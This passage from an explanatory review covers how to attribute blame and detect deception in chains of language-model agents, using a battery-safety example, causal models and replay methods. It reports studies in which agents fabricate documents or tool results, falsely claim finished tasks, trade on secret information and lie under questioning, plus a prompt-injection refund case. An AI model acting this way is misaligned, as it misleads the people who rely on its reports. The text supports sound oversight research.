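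A provenance graph can show that C used B's line, but not whether that line justifies "tests confirm", so an investigator still has to compare the claims. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of this field, makes the same distinction, noting that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The survey also found that few systems report any protection of their logs against tampering, which is a serious gap if a deceptive agent can edit the log. Developers can also pass provenance to the next agent, but an investigator needs a copy that the agents can't change.

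### When the log is missing

People often copy an AI system's answer into an email or report without the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a record of authorship in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities with which it chooses its words. A reader can't see the effect, but an auditor who holds all the keys can slide a window along the text, calculate which agent's key best fits each stretch, and look for the points where the best fit changes. This divides the text into segments, each with a likely author. The researchers report accurate results even after removing the agents' names and blurring the boundaries between their messages.

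The method requires the developers to set up the keys beforehand and assumes the agents apply them honestly. It can identify only who wrote the words that survive. In the battery example, the auditor would learn at best that C wrote all of "tests confirm it is safe", though the sentence is probably too short for a statistical signal. B's contribution was a deletion, which leaves no words to trace. The method suits a long report that several agents wrote in parts better than a chain in which each agent rewrites the last one's message.

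### How well automatic attribution works

Comparing every claim by hand takes a long time in a log with dozens of steps, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a multi-agent system's failure. The first benchmark for it, Who&When, was released in 2025 and contained 184 failed runs in which people had marked both. The best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

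Results have improved considerably since then. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) break each log into subtasks, write down what a correct result for each would look like, and work backwards from the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to read the log and name the step. The table gives both papers' results on Who&When alongside BLADE's, as percentages of runs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

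| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each | 66.7 | 52.4 | 82.1 | 39.3 |

The best scores on long logs are the least certain because they probably come from only 28 runs. Every long-log score that Zheng and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/28, and with so few runs, a different result on one of them would change a score by 3.6 points. Even if the scores are accurate, the best methods miss the exact step about half the time in short logs and more often in long ones.

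Full logs make it much easier to find the step that caused a failure. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that could search the complete record named the right component in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its step accuracy fell to 17 per cent. It reached 33.3 per cent when the agent could rerun parts of the failed system. In these tests the agent was given the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator of a real failure may not have. Without that answer, step accuracy with the full record was 26.1 per cent.

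In a long log, it is often enough to find a step close to the one where the error occurred. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one common prompting method found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of Who&When runs, depending on the model, but came within three steps in about 60 per cent. This is some reason to use a model to narrow down a search. An approximate answer does not help in the battery example, where "within three steps" covers every agent in the chain.

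Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts marked every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code. When the researchers asked models for several answers and accepted any that matched an expert's, the models did much better than earlier benchmarks had suggested. The paper concludes that the earlier benchmarks were at fault, not the models.

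That is probably only part of the explanation. Several guesses at several acceptable answers will succeed more often than one guess at one answer, whatever the model's ability. Clear rules also seem to reduce disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of which step to blame, and before any discussion the annotators' agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, three sensible people could read the battery log and each blame a different agent, A for leaving out the count, B for cutting the doubt, or C for inventing a confirmation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the correct verdict is "unresolved" if the evidence can't distinguish between plausible causes, which a judge that must always name a culprit can't return.

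High scores on artificial failures deserve more suspicion. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, so it could not detect that a step contradicted an earlier one. It still found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs in two of the systems. In one of these, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was enough. Models trained on those labels came to depend on this artefact. They scored nearly 100 per cent, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error.

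Xu and Gao also tested a word-based classifier on another benchmark, which mixes injected errors with natural ones. The classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but it found 65.7 per cent of the injected errors and only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the injected errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. BLADE's accuracy of 80.9 per cent on one set of injected failures is therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform in real investigations than its 31 and 54 per cent on Who&When.

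When a model names the wrong step, the log may still contain enough information to identify the right one. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, as it read the short logs. The classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. Better ways of extracting an answer from the model could therefore improve attribution even without a better log.

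### Counting repairs and harms

An investigator who knows the correct answer can check each agent's work directly instead of asking a judge. Barrak (2025) did this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using chains of three agents that answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question with access to that answer, and a critic gave the final answer. An agent "repaired" the chain if it replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and "harmed" it if it did the reverse. If the final answer was wrong, Barrak blamed the last agent that had harmed the chain, or the planner if no agent had.

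Most uncorrected errors began with the planner. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o introduced an error in 40.5 per cent of cases as planner, compared with 7.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later agents seldom changed the result in either direction:

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
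| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The same model can behave quite differently in different roles. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired far more than it harmed as an executor, but as a critic its repairs exceeded its harms by only about one percentage point. These models are now old, and the rates also depend on which model came before. Gemini was also the planner in two of the three chains where it was the executor, and as planner it made few mistakes to repair, so its low repair rate doesn't show that it is bad at repairing. GPT-4o's low rate is harder to explain this way, because as executor it followed either itself or Claude, both of which made more mistakes.

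This method works for claims that can be checked against a record. An investigator can mark C's "tests confirm" as a harm because the test record shows that it is false. Nobody knows whether the pack is safe if cooled, so the investigator can't check B's claim against a correct answer and can only mark that its wording went beyond the evidence.

### Three steps that are easy to confuse

Suppose A had also miscopied the record and written that 2 of 60 cells overheated. B left out the count and the words "not confirmed". C had the test record and had been told to check B's line against it, but didn't.

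A made the first false step, but correcting it alone would not have helped the manager, because B did not pass the count on. B made the decisive error. Who&When defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust, and it attributes the failure to the earliest such error. B could have made that correction by keeping "not confirmed". C had the last chance to repair the error, since it had both the record and the job of checking it.

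Benchmarks use different rules for deciding which of these steps to blame. Chen and colleagues hold that a failure isn't inevitable while an agent with a duty to check can still catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, they blame the verifier, so they would blame C here. Wang, Wu and colleagues trace corrupted data back to the agent that first corrupted it, and excuse an error that a later agent corrected. A judge can therefore lose marks for applying a different rule from the benchmark's, even if its account of what happened is correct.

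These steps often lie far apart in real logs. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the median run, this fault came 18 per cent of the way through. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs they studied, it came before the step that people had marked as decisive. In 72 per cent of their 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and models often place errors at the wrong step.

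An investigator should report all three steps, because each has a different use. The first false step helps identify which other messages might need correcting, for instance if A sent the wrong count to another team. The decisive step is where a change would have prevented this failure, though confirming that usually means rerunning the chain. The last chance to repair the error shows which check didn't work.

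### Why task failure is a poor measure of deception

These benchmarks measure how well a method explains why a task failed, but a task can succeed even when its user is deceived. If the battery pack turns out to be safe and sells well, there is no failure to explain, yet the manager still approved it in the false belief that tests had confirmed its safety. Tasks also often fail without anybody being misled, because an agent chooses a bad plan or gets stuck.

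The labels also don't record what an agent knew or wanted. As Xu and Gao explain, *Who&When Pro* injects an error by adding an instruction to one agent's prompt. The agent that the benchmark marks as responsible was therefore following its prompt, much like a B that was ordered to be brief. Finding that agent is useful for debugging, but the label is not evidence of deceit.

Deliberate deception may also be harder to locate than an honest mistake. Many of these methods look for a step that conflicts with its source or with the rest of the log, and an honest agent has no reason to hide such a conflict. An agent that wanted the manager to approve the pack could avoid creating a conflict by choosing true but misleading statements, or by leaving out the overheating data and citing its word limit. A method that finds half of all honest mistakes could therefore find a much smaller share of deliberate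 deceptions.

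## Testing which agents caused the false output

Comparing the handoffs shows where a claim changed, but not whether the change affected the user. For example, B may have cut a caveat that C would have cut anyway. To find out which agents caused the manager's false belief, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, first by reasoning it through and then, if possible, by rerunning the chain.

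### A causal model of the battery chain

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations that show how the variables depend on one another. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) divides the variables into two kinds. Exogenous variables describe the background and get their values from outside the model. Endogenous variables get their values from the equations, and only they can be causes.

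A simple model of variant 4, in which every agent followed its instructions, has one background variable, *u*, which is 1 because B has orders to be brief. The other variables are:

- *b*, which is 1 if B drops "not confirmed". B does this when it has orders to be brief, so *b* = *u*.
- *t*, which is 1 if C writes "tests confirm". C does this only if the doubt is gone, so *t* = *b*.
- *f*, which is 1 if the manager reads a false claim, so *f* = *t*.

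The equations work in one direction only. Changing B's message changes C's, but forcing C to write something else doesn't alter what B wrote earlier. To model an intervention, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and recompute everything that depends on it.

Under the but-for test, which courts often use, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If we set *b* to 0, *t* and *f* both become 0. If we set *t* to 0, *f* also becomes 0. B's omission and C's claim about tests are therefore both but-for causes.

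A chain often has several but-for causes. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a car whose driver isn't paying attention. A detector signals an obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes. The car would have crashed if either system had been off, so both are but-for causes of the safe outcome.

A's omission of the overheating count can't be a cause in our model, because the model has no variable for it. Halpern similarly notes that smoking can't be identified as a cause of lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. We could add the variable, but we would then need an equation for what B would have done with the count, and we can't get one from the log because B never received the count. In Halpern's view, disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and writing the model out at least shows where people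 differ.

### When another agent would have done the same

Now suppose that C also had orders to remove any doubt it received, but B had already removed it. Let *c* be 1 if C removes the doubt and 0 otherwise. C removes it exactly when B doesn't, so *c* = 1 − *b*. For simplicity, we count the output as false if either agent removes the doubt, so *f* is 1 if *b* or *c* is 1.

In the actual run, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *f* = 1. If we set *b* to 0, *c* becomes 1 and the output is still false. B's omission therefore fails the but-for test, although B is the only agent that removed anything.

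Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test too, but nearly everyone would say she broke the bottle.

The Halpern-Pearl definition, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001, extends the but-for test to such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. A candidate event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

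1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. We can hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, so that changing the candidate removes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions. This excludes irrelevant additions, such as "dropping a lit match and sneezing" as the cause of a fire.

B's omission meets all three conditions. The first holds because the omission and the false output both happened. The second holds because if we keep *c* at its actual value of 0 and set *b* to 0, neither agent drops the doubt and *f* becomes 0. The third holds automatically because the candidate cause is a single event.

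C's handling of the doubt is not a cause of the false output. C left the message's level of doubt unchanged (*c* = 0), and changing *c* to 1 doesn't remove the false output, whatever else we hold fixed.

We can hold *c* at 0, even though C would have dropped the doubt, because C did not in fact drop it, just as Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. Halpern's version allows us to hold variables only at the values they actually had. The 2001 version also allowed other values, which led to some odd results. For example, loading a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a death when somebody else shot the victim with another gun.

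The result depends on having a variable that distinguishes the two agents. Without *c*, we could not represent that the doubt was already missing when the message reached C. Halpern compares this to showing in court which side a bullet entered from. In a chain, the log of C's input provides the equivalent evidence.

The small model covers only who removed the doubt, so it doesn't show that C had nothing to do with the false belief. If we added a variable for C's decision to write "tests confirm", that decision would be a but-for cause of the manager's belief that tests had been done. A causal finding is about a particular act, so "C was not a cause" is incomplete until the investigator names the act.

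Sometimes two agents make the same mistake. Suppose B and a fourth agent, D, each summarise A's message, both leave out the doubt, and C writes "tests confirm" if either summary lacks it. Correcting only one summary leaves the false output in place, but correcting both removes it. Under Halpern's version, the two omissions together are the cause, and each is only part of it. The earlier versions would count each omission as a cause by itself. Either wording is acceptable for an investigator, since both identify the same two agents.

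*CAM* (2026) applied the three conditions to teams of language models that write code, to measure how much different features of these systems matter. We can check the conditions by hand in a chain of three agents, but this is harder in long chains because there are many more sets of variables to try holding fixed.

### Checks that nobody made

Failing to act can also be a cause, as in the earlier case where C skipped its check of B's line against the test record. Let *v* be 1 if C makes the check and 0 if it doesn't. A check would have revealed the problem, so *f* is 1 only if *b* = 1 and *v* = 0. Changing either value removes the false output, so B's omission and C's missing check are both but-for causes.

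An omitted check needs its own variable, since otherwise the analysis leaves it out. But adding variables freely makes too many omissions count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a patient stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. The hospital's 99 other doctors didn't treat him either. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes.

One solution is to rank situations by how normal they are. An omission then counts as a cause only if undoing it would lead to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not other people's, so only the assigned doctor's omission can count as a cause. Normality can depend on how often something happens, on moral rules or on agreed conventions. In a chain of agents, the obvious way to decide what is normal is to look at each agent's instructions. C's failure to check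 the output counts as a cause if checking was C's job, but an agent that was only told to format text did not cause the false output by failing to check it.

Halpern warns that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom, because a convenient ranking can rule out any cause. It would be sensible to write down each agent's duties before identifying which agents are causes.

The ranking can also bring intent into the analysis. In law, if Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it, Anne is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he was malicious. By the same rule, B's careless omission might not count as a cause if C deliberately exploited it. An investigator who wants to establish causes before intentions should leave this rule out at first.

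### When later agents react to earlier ones

Agents in a chain act in order, and each knows only part of what has happened. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) models this by giving each agent an information state, which contains everything its decision depends on. For C, that would be its instructions and whatever it received from B.

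One of their examples has the same structure as the preemption case. An assassin poisons a victim's water, but would have poisoned it a little later if it had not already contained poison. If we apply the but-for test to combinations of actions, the cause is a strange pair, the early poisoning and the later decision not to poison. In the battery example, the pair would be B's dropping the doubt and C's not dropping it. Halpern's version gives the more natural answer that the cause is the first poisoning or, in the battery example, B's omission.

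Their other example counts against Halpern's version. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there, the victim survives, so under Halpern's version the bodyguard's choice is an actual cause of the death. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, since the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

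This could happen in a chain with one dishonest agent. Suppose B can include only one warning, either about the need for cooling or about the lack of confirmation. C wants the manager to approve the pack, so it reads B's warning and adds a false reassurance about the other problem. B warns about cooling, so C writes "tests confirm". If we hold C's sentence fixed, B's choice counts as a cause of the manager's false belief, even though C would have misled the manager either way.

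Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this. It starts with a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if changed together, where changing only some of them would not have been enough. We then compare what each agent behind these actions would have known in the changed version of events, its information state, with what it knew in the actual run. If the information state is the same, the agent's action is part of the cause. Otherwise, the action is only a contingency, a condition under which the cause makes a difference.

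In the preemption case, the set contains B's omission and C's inaction. B would still have received the same message from A, so its omission is the cause. C would have received a different message from B, so its inaction is a contingency. In the case of the two warnings, changing only C's sentence would protect the manager, so C's sentence is the cause and B's choice is not.

The researchers measured how often the definitions disagree in Goofspiel, a card game they adapted for two teams of two. They analysed games that one team had failed to win. When each player had six cards, the team took 12 actions per game. In at least half of those games, Halpern's version counted two or more of the 12 as parts of causes even though the player would have had different information when taking them. The researchers judged Halpern's version against their own standard, so the result doesn't show how often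 people would find its answers wrong. It does suggest that the bodyguard problem also arises outside philosophers' examples, when agents respond to each other.

All these calculations assume we know how each agent would have behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the players' strategies and every random event, but nobody has an equation for what C would write if it received a different message.

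Chance adds another difficulty, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so even a complete description of C's input wouldn't determine its output. Halpern includes chance in the background variables, and *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines causation for models whose equations allow several outcomes. With either approach, we still have to run C again to find out what it would have written.

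### Redrawing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a recorded run as a structural causal model and tests it by experiment. For each step, the procedure is to:

1. keep all the earlier steps exactly as recorded;
2. give the agent its original input and have the same model produce the step again;
3. run all the later steps afresh, so that they respond to the new text;
4. repeat this many times and count how often the output is bad;
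5. compare the result with the original run, using confidence intervals.

In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the method is meant to find the step before it, where the agent decides to issue the refund.

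The table shows what such a replay might look like for the battery example. The numbers are illustrative, and "false" means the manager reads that tests confirm the pack is safe.

| Replay | False outputs in 100 reruns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw A's message, then run B and C | 36 | 27–46 |
| Keep A's message, redraw B's, then run C | 40 | 31–50 |
| Keep A's and B's messages, redraw C's | 100 | 96–100 |

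Redrawing A's message prevented the false output in 64 per cent of reruns, but this does not show that A mattered more than B. Every rerun in the first row also redrew B's message, and B drops the doubt only about 40 per cent of the time. We would therefore expect about 40 false outputs in the first row even if A's new messages were no better than the original. The first two rows differ by only 4 percentage points, with an interval from −9 to 17, so the difference is no evidence that redrawing A had any effect of its own.

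Any early step can show a spurious effect in this way, because redrawing it gives all the later steps another chance to go well. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step at which redrawing still makes a measurable difference. In the table, this is B's step, because C made the false claim every time once B had written "safe if cooled".

A weakness of the rule is that "measurable" depends on the number of reruns. If redrawing C's message avoided the false claim 2 per cent of the time, 100 reruns would probably not distinguish this from zero, but 1,000 would. The point of commitment would then move to C, even though redrawing its message hardly ever helps. Investigators should therefore report the size of each effect alongside the verdict.

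Shah tested the method on small artificial models in which the right answer was known. In one, it correctly identified the middle step of three as decisive. This is a useful test of the statistics, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents. Redrawing single steps also can't divide responsibility for a failure that two steps caused jointly. For those cases Shah uses Shapley values, a way of sharing credit among contributors.

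A bigger problem for investigating deception is that redrawing can't detect an agent that always behaves the same way. C wrote "tests confirm" in all 100 reruns, so redrawing its message had no effect, even though that message was the one containing the false claim and was a cause by the but-for test. A model that lied at every opportunity would produce the same row. Shah's software can also force a particular action or switch to a different model from a chosen step onwards, and an investigator who suspects a consistent liar needs one of these tests instead.

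### Putting in a corrected message

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tests a step by replacing it with a corrected version. A language model reads the suspect step, the steps before it and feedback on the failure, then writes three corrections that change as little as possible. The method then reruns the later steps or, where this isn't possible, uses a model to predict the result. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the original step counts as causally responsible.

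Correcting C's message would identify C as a cause. Replacing "tests confirm it is safe" with "safe if cooled" removes the claim about tests, even though C would never have written the better version. Correcting a step shows whether a better message would have helped, while redrawing it shows whether the agent might have acted differently by chance.

CausalFlow found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. The model writing the corrections was given the correct answer. When the researchers withheld it, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on a set of hard web-search questions and by 6 points on medical questions. The researchers had instructed the model not to use the answer directly, but some corrections may still have worked by supplying the answer rather than by fixing the error at that step.

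Some corrections may also succeed by luck, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) points out. In the battery example, B keeps the doubt about 60 per cent of the time. If we tried three useless corrections to A's message, there would be about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) that at least one would be followed by an acceptable output.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) handles this with a placebo. The method puts the agent's original action back at the same step, lets the agent continue afresh, and subtracts the placebo's success rate from the corrected action's. For A's message, the placebo is already in the table's second row, which keeps A's words and gives 40 false outputs. Suppose we add the overheating count to A's message and get 12 false outputs in 100 reruns. Adding the count then lowers the rate of false outputs by 28 percentage points, with an interval from 16 to 40 (these numbers are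 illustrative too).

So A's omission of the count did matter. Redrawing A's message didn't show this because the new versions usually omitted the count too. The choice of replacement can reverse the answer, so every finding should include the replacement used, as in "A's message caused the false output, compared with one that included the count".

Canale and Soulis used their method to test 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated online retailer. Each model saw a whole run and could replace one action. The best model raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did, so changing a single step can often rescue a long run. The researchers caution that a repair can work without changing the earliest cause of the failure. Similarly, giving C the test record might prevent nearly every false output, but this wouldn't show that C had removed the doubt.

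### How far to trust a replay

A replay is informative only if the rerun chain behaves like the original, which is hard to guarantee with models that a company hosts for many customers. Developers can remove deliberate randomness by setting a model to always choose the most likely token. But *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that differences in hardware, or in how the server groups requests, can slightly change the calculations and flip a close choice between tokens, which then changes the text that follows.

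*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations and found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If B was nearly certain to drop "not confirmed", small variations wouldn't matter much. They would matter more if B was about as likely to keep the phrase as to drop it, which is also when an investigator would most like to know what made the difference.

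An investigator who runs the model locally has better options. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that changes the input but reuses the random numbers from the original run. A token then stays the same unless the change made some alternative more likely relative to it. This comes closer to showing what B would have written in this particular run, whereas ordinary redrawing shows how B tends to behave.

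The agents' environment also has to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so any differences came from the environment. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

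The restored copies differed from the original run because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Including it removed every difference. The five copies of each state always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The differences did not change the final scores here, but they could matter more with a language model, which might respond to a failed tool by trying another approach.

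The remedy is to replay the chain with nothing changed and report how often the replay matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's. They also point out that editing a message doesn't undo its other effects. If A had also entered "safe if cooled" in a product database, correcting only its message would leave the false entry for C to find. To measure the full effect of A's mistake, we would have to restart the chain from before A wrote either the message or the entry.

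Even a perfect replay can't establish what an agent knew or intended. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman alone causes the prisoner's death, although he knows no more than the other nine. Likewise, a replay in which B's omission is decisive could look the same whether B left out the overheating to save space or to hide it and get the pack approved.

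## Telling deception from error and from good-faith relaying

An agent that helped cause the manager's false belief may have deceived, made a mistake or relayed a claim in good faith. To tell which, an investigator has to find out what the agent believed and what it was trying to bring about. Five questions help:

1. Did its input contain the truth?
2. What does it answer when someone asks it directly and alone?
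3. Does its message change when the listener's decision or its own goal changes?
4. Does its private plan state an aim to mislead?
5. Did it have orders to check the claim, and did it skip the check?

All five take some work, but the message itself often proves very little.

### How much a dropped hedge proves

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of summarisers deceive, and that a deceiver leaves out the doubt 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that honest summarisers leave it out 60 per cent of the time because they are summarising. Out of 10,000 summarisers, 475 of the 500 deceivers and 5,700 of the 9,500 honest ones would leave out the doubt. If B left it out, the probability that B is a deceiver is 475 / (475 + 5,700), or about 8 per cent.

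If honest summarisers drop the doubt only 5 per cent of the time, 475 of them drop it, the same number as deceivers. The probability that a summariser who dropped the doubt is a deceiver then rises to 50 per cent.

The odds that B is deceptive start at 1 to 19. The dropped hedge multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, in the first case and by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in the second, so the investigator needs to know how often an honest agent with B's model and instructions would drop the hedge. Published rates vary too much to use here, but the investigator can easily measure the rate by giving the same model the same instructions and a batch of similar reports in which it has nothing to gain from dropping a hedge.

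Multiplying the odds of deceit by 1.6 each time B drops the doubt is valid only if an honest summariser who dropped it in earlier reports is still as likely as before to keep it in the next. Under that assumption, dropping it in ten reports out of ten raises the probability of deceit from 5 to 84 per cent. But if 60 per cent of honest summarisers always drop hedges because of their instructions, and the rest never do, ten omissions are no stronger evidence of deceit than one.

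The probability of deception also depends on how many summarisers deceive in the first place. If 25 per cent do, and honest summarisers drop a particular hedge 60 per cent of the time, the probability that a summariser that dropped it is deceptive is about 35 per cent.

### How often agents mislead those they report to

The actual base rate of deception depends heavily on the model and the situation. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 simple tasks in which something was broken or missing, without asking them to deceive or putting them under special pressure. Some tasks required the agent to answer a question from an attached file that none of its tools could open. On average, agents answered without reporting the problem 62.5 per cent of the time, with a range from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-k2. Other tasks required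 the agent to download a document that did not exist. On average, agents wrote the document themselves and passed it off as the real one in 45 per cent of these tasks. GPT-5 never did so, because it labelled the files it made up as synthetic.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, adding pressure such as an order from someone in authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A judging model found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's 472 classifiable runs, 1.73 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and 24.84 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

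In another task, agents had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

Short tests may understate how often agents deceive. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one agent report to a supervising agent over 14 linked consulting tasks. Deception became more common as pressure rose, and some models that seemed honest in short tests deceived a good deal in this one. Some of this deception was visible only to an auditor who read the whole history, which is a reason to examine more of an agent's record than the one suspicious handoff.

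Working in a chain may raise the rate further. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated an investment firm in which an agent learns of a secret merger. Either one agent did all the work or a team of three split it. In the chain version, Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and reported to the manager. Teams traded on the secret, hid the reason and kept hiding it under questioning in 62.2 per cent of runs, compared with 31.0 per cent for single agents.

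Teams differed from single agents more in how often they made the illicit trade than in how often they stuck to a lie. Teams made the trade in 68.2 per cent of cases and single agents in 35.4 per cent, but both nearly always stuck to a deceptive report once they had given it (99.8 per cent for teams and 96.5 per cent for single agents). If teams had made the trade just as often but lied and persisted at the single agents' rates, their overall rate of doing all three would still have been about 60 per cent. The seven models tested were all open and none was recent, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

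### What was in the agent's input

An investigator can begin with the log of each agent's input. Zhang and colleagues have useful rules for deciding what an agent knew and when. An agent knows a fact only after receiving it. If it writes a command and a report in the same turn, the command's result isn't evidence of what it knew when it wrote the report, because the result arrives a turn later. Leaving out a fact counts as concealment only if the agent already knew it, the fact was important, and the report implied completeness or otherwise called for disclosure. An agent that trusts a corrupted tool result, with no reason to notice the corruption, has not deceived anyone. By the same reasoning, C did not deceive anyone merely by trusting B's line.

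An agent's input can contain a fact that the agent never uses, as often happens in long logs, so signs that the agent registered the fact are better evidence than its presence in the input. Guo and colleagues describe a run in which an agent searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. The log showed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In their conference slides (2026), they argue that such cases differ from hallucination because the agent recognises that it is stuck and then substitutes or makes up evidence. This is convincing about what the agent knew, since its search had just returned no dose, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave one anyway.

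An agent can also be deceptive when its input did not contain the truth. Deception requires only that the speaker not believe the claim, so the investigator should also check whether anything in the input supports what the agent said. If C's input had never mentioned a test or a test report, C could hardly have had evidence for believing "tests confirm".

Even then, C might have been confused. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool results into its own reply, including return numbers, and reported that it had returned some purchases. The real tools had recorded only errors. The model may have done this deliberately, or it may have mistaken its invented results for real ones. About 83 per cent of the deceptions that Zhang and colleagues classified were explicit false claims like this. They instructed their judging model to exclude innocent errors,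 but it could classify an explicit false claim as deception without evidence that the agent already knew the truth. The rates in *AgentDecept* are therefore better evidence of how often reports mislead than of how often agents intend to mislead.

### Asking the agent directly and alone

An investigator can test whether B understood that the claim was unconfirmed by giving a fresh copy of the same model the same facts, without B's role or incentives, and asking it, "Has any test confirmed that the pack is safe?" If the copy reliably answers no, ignorance is unlikely to explain why B's message implied yes.

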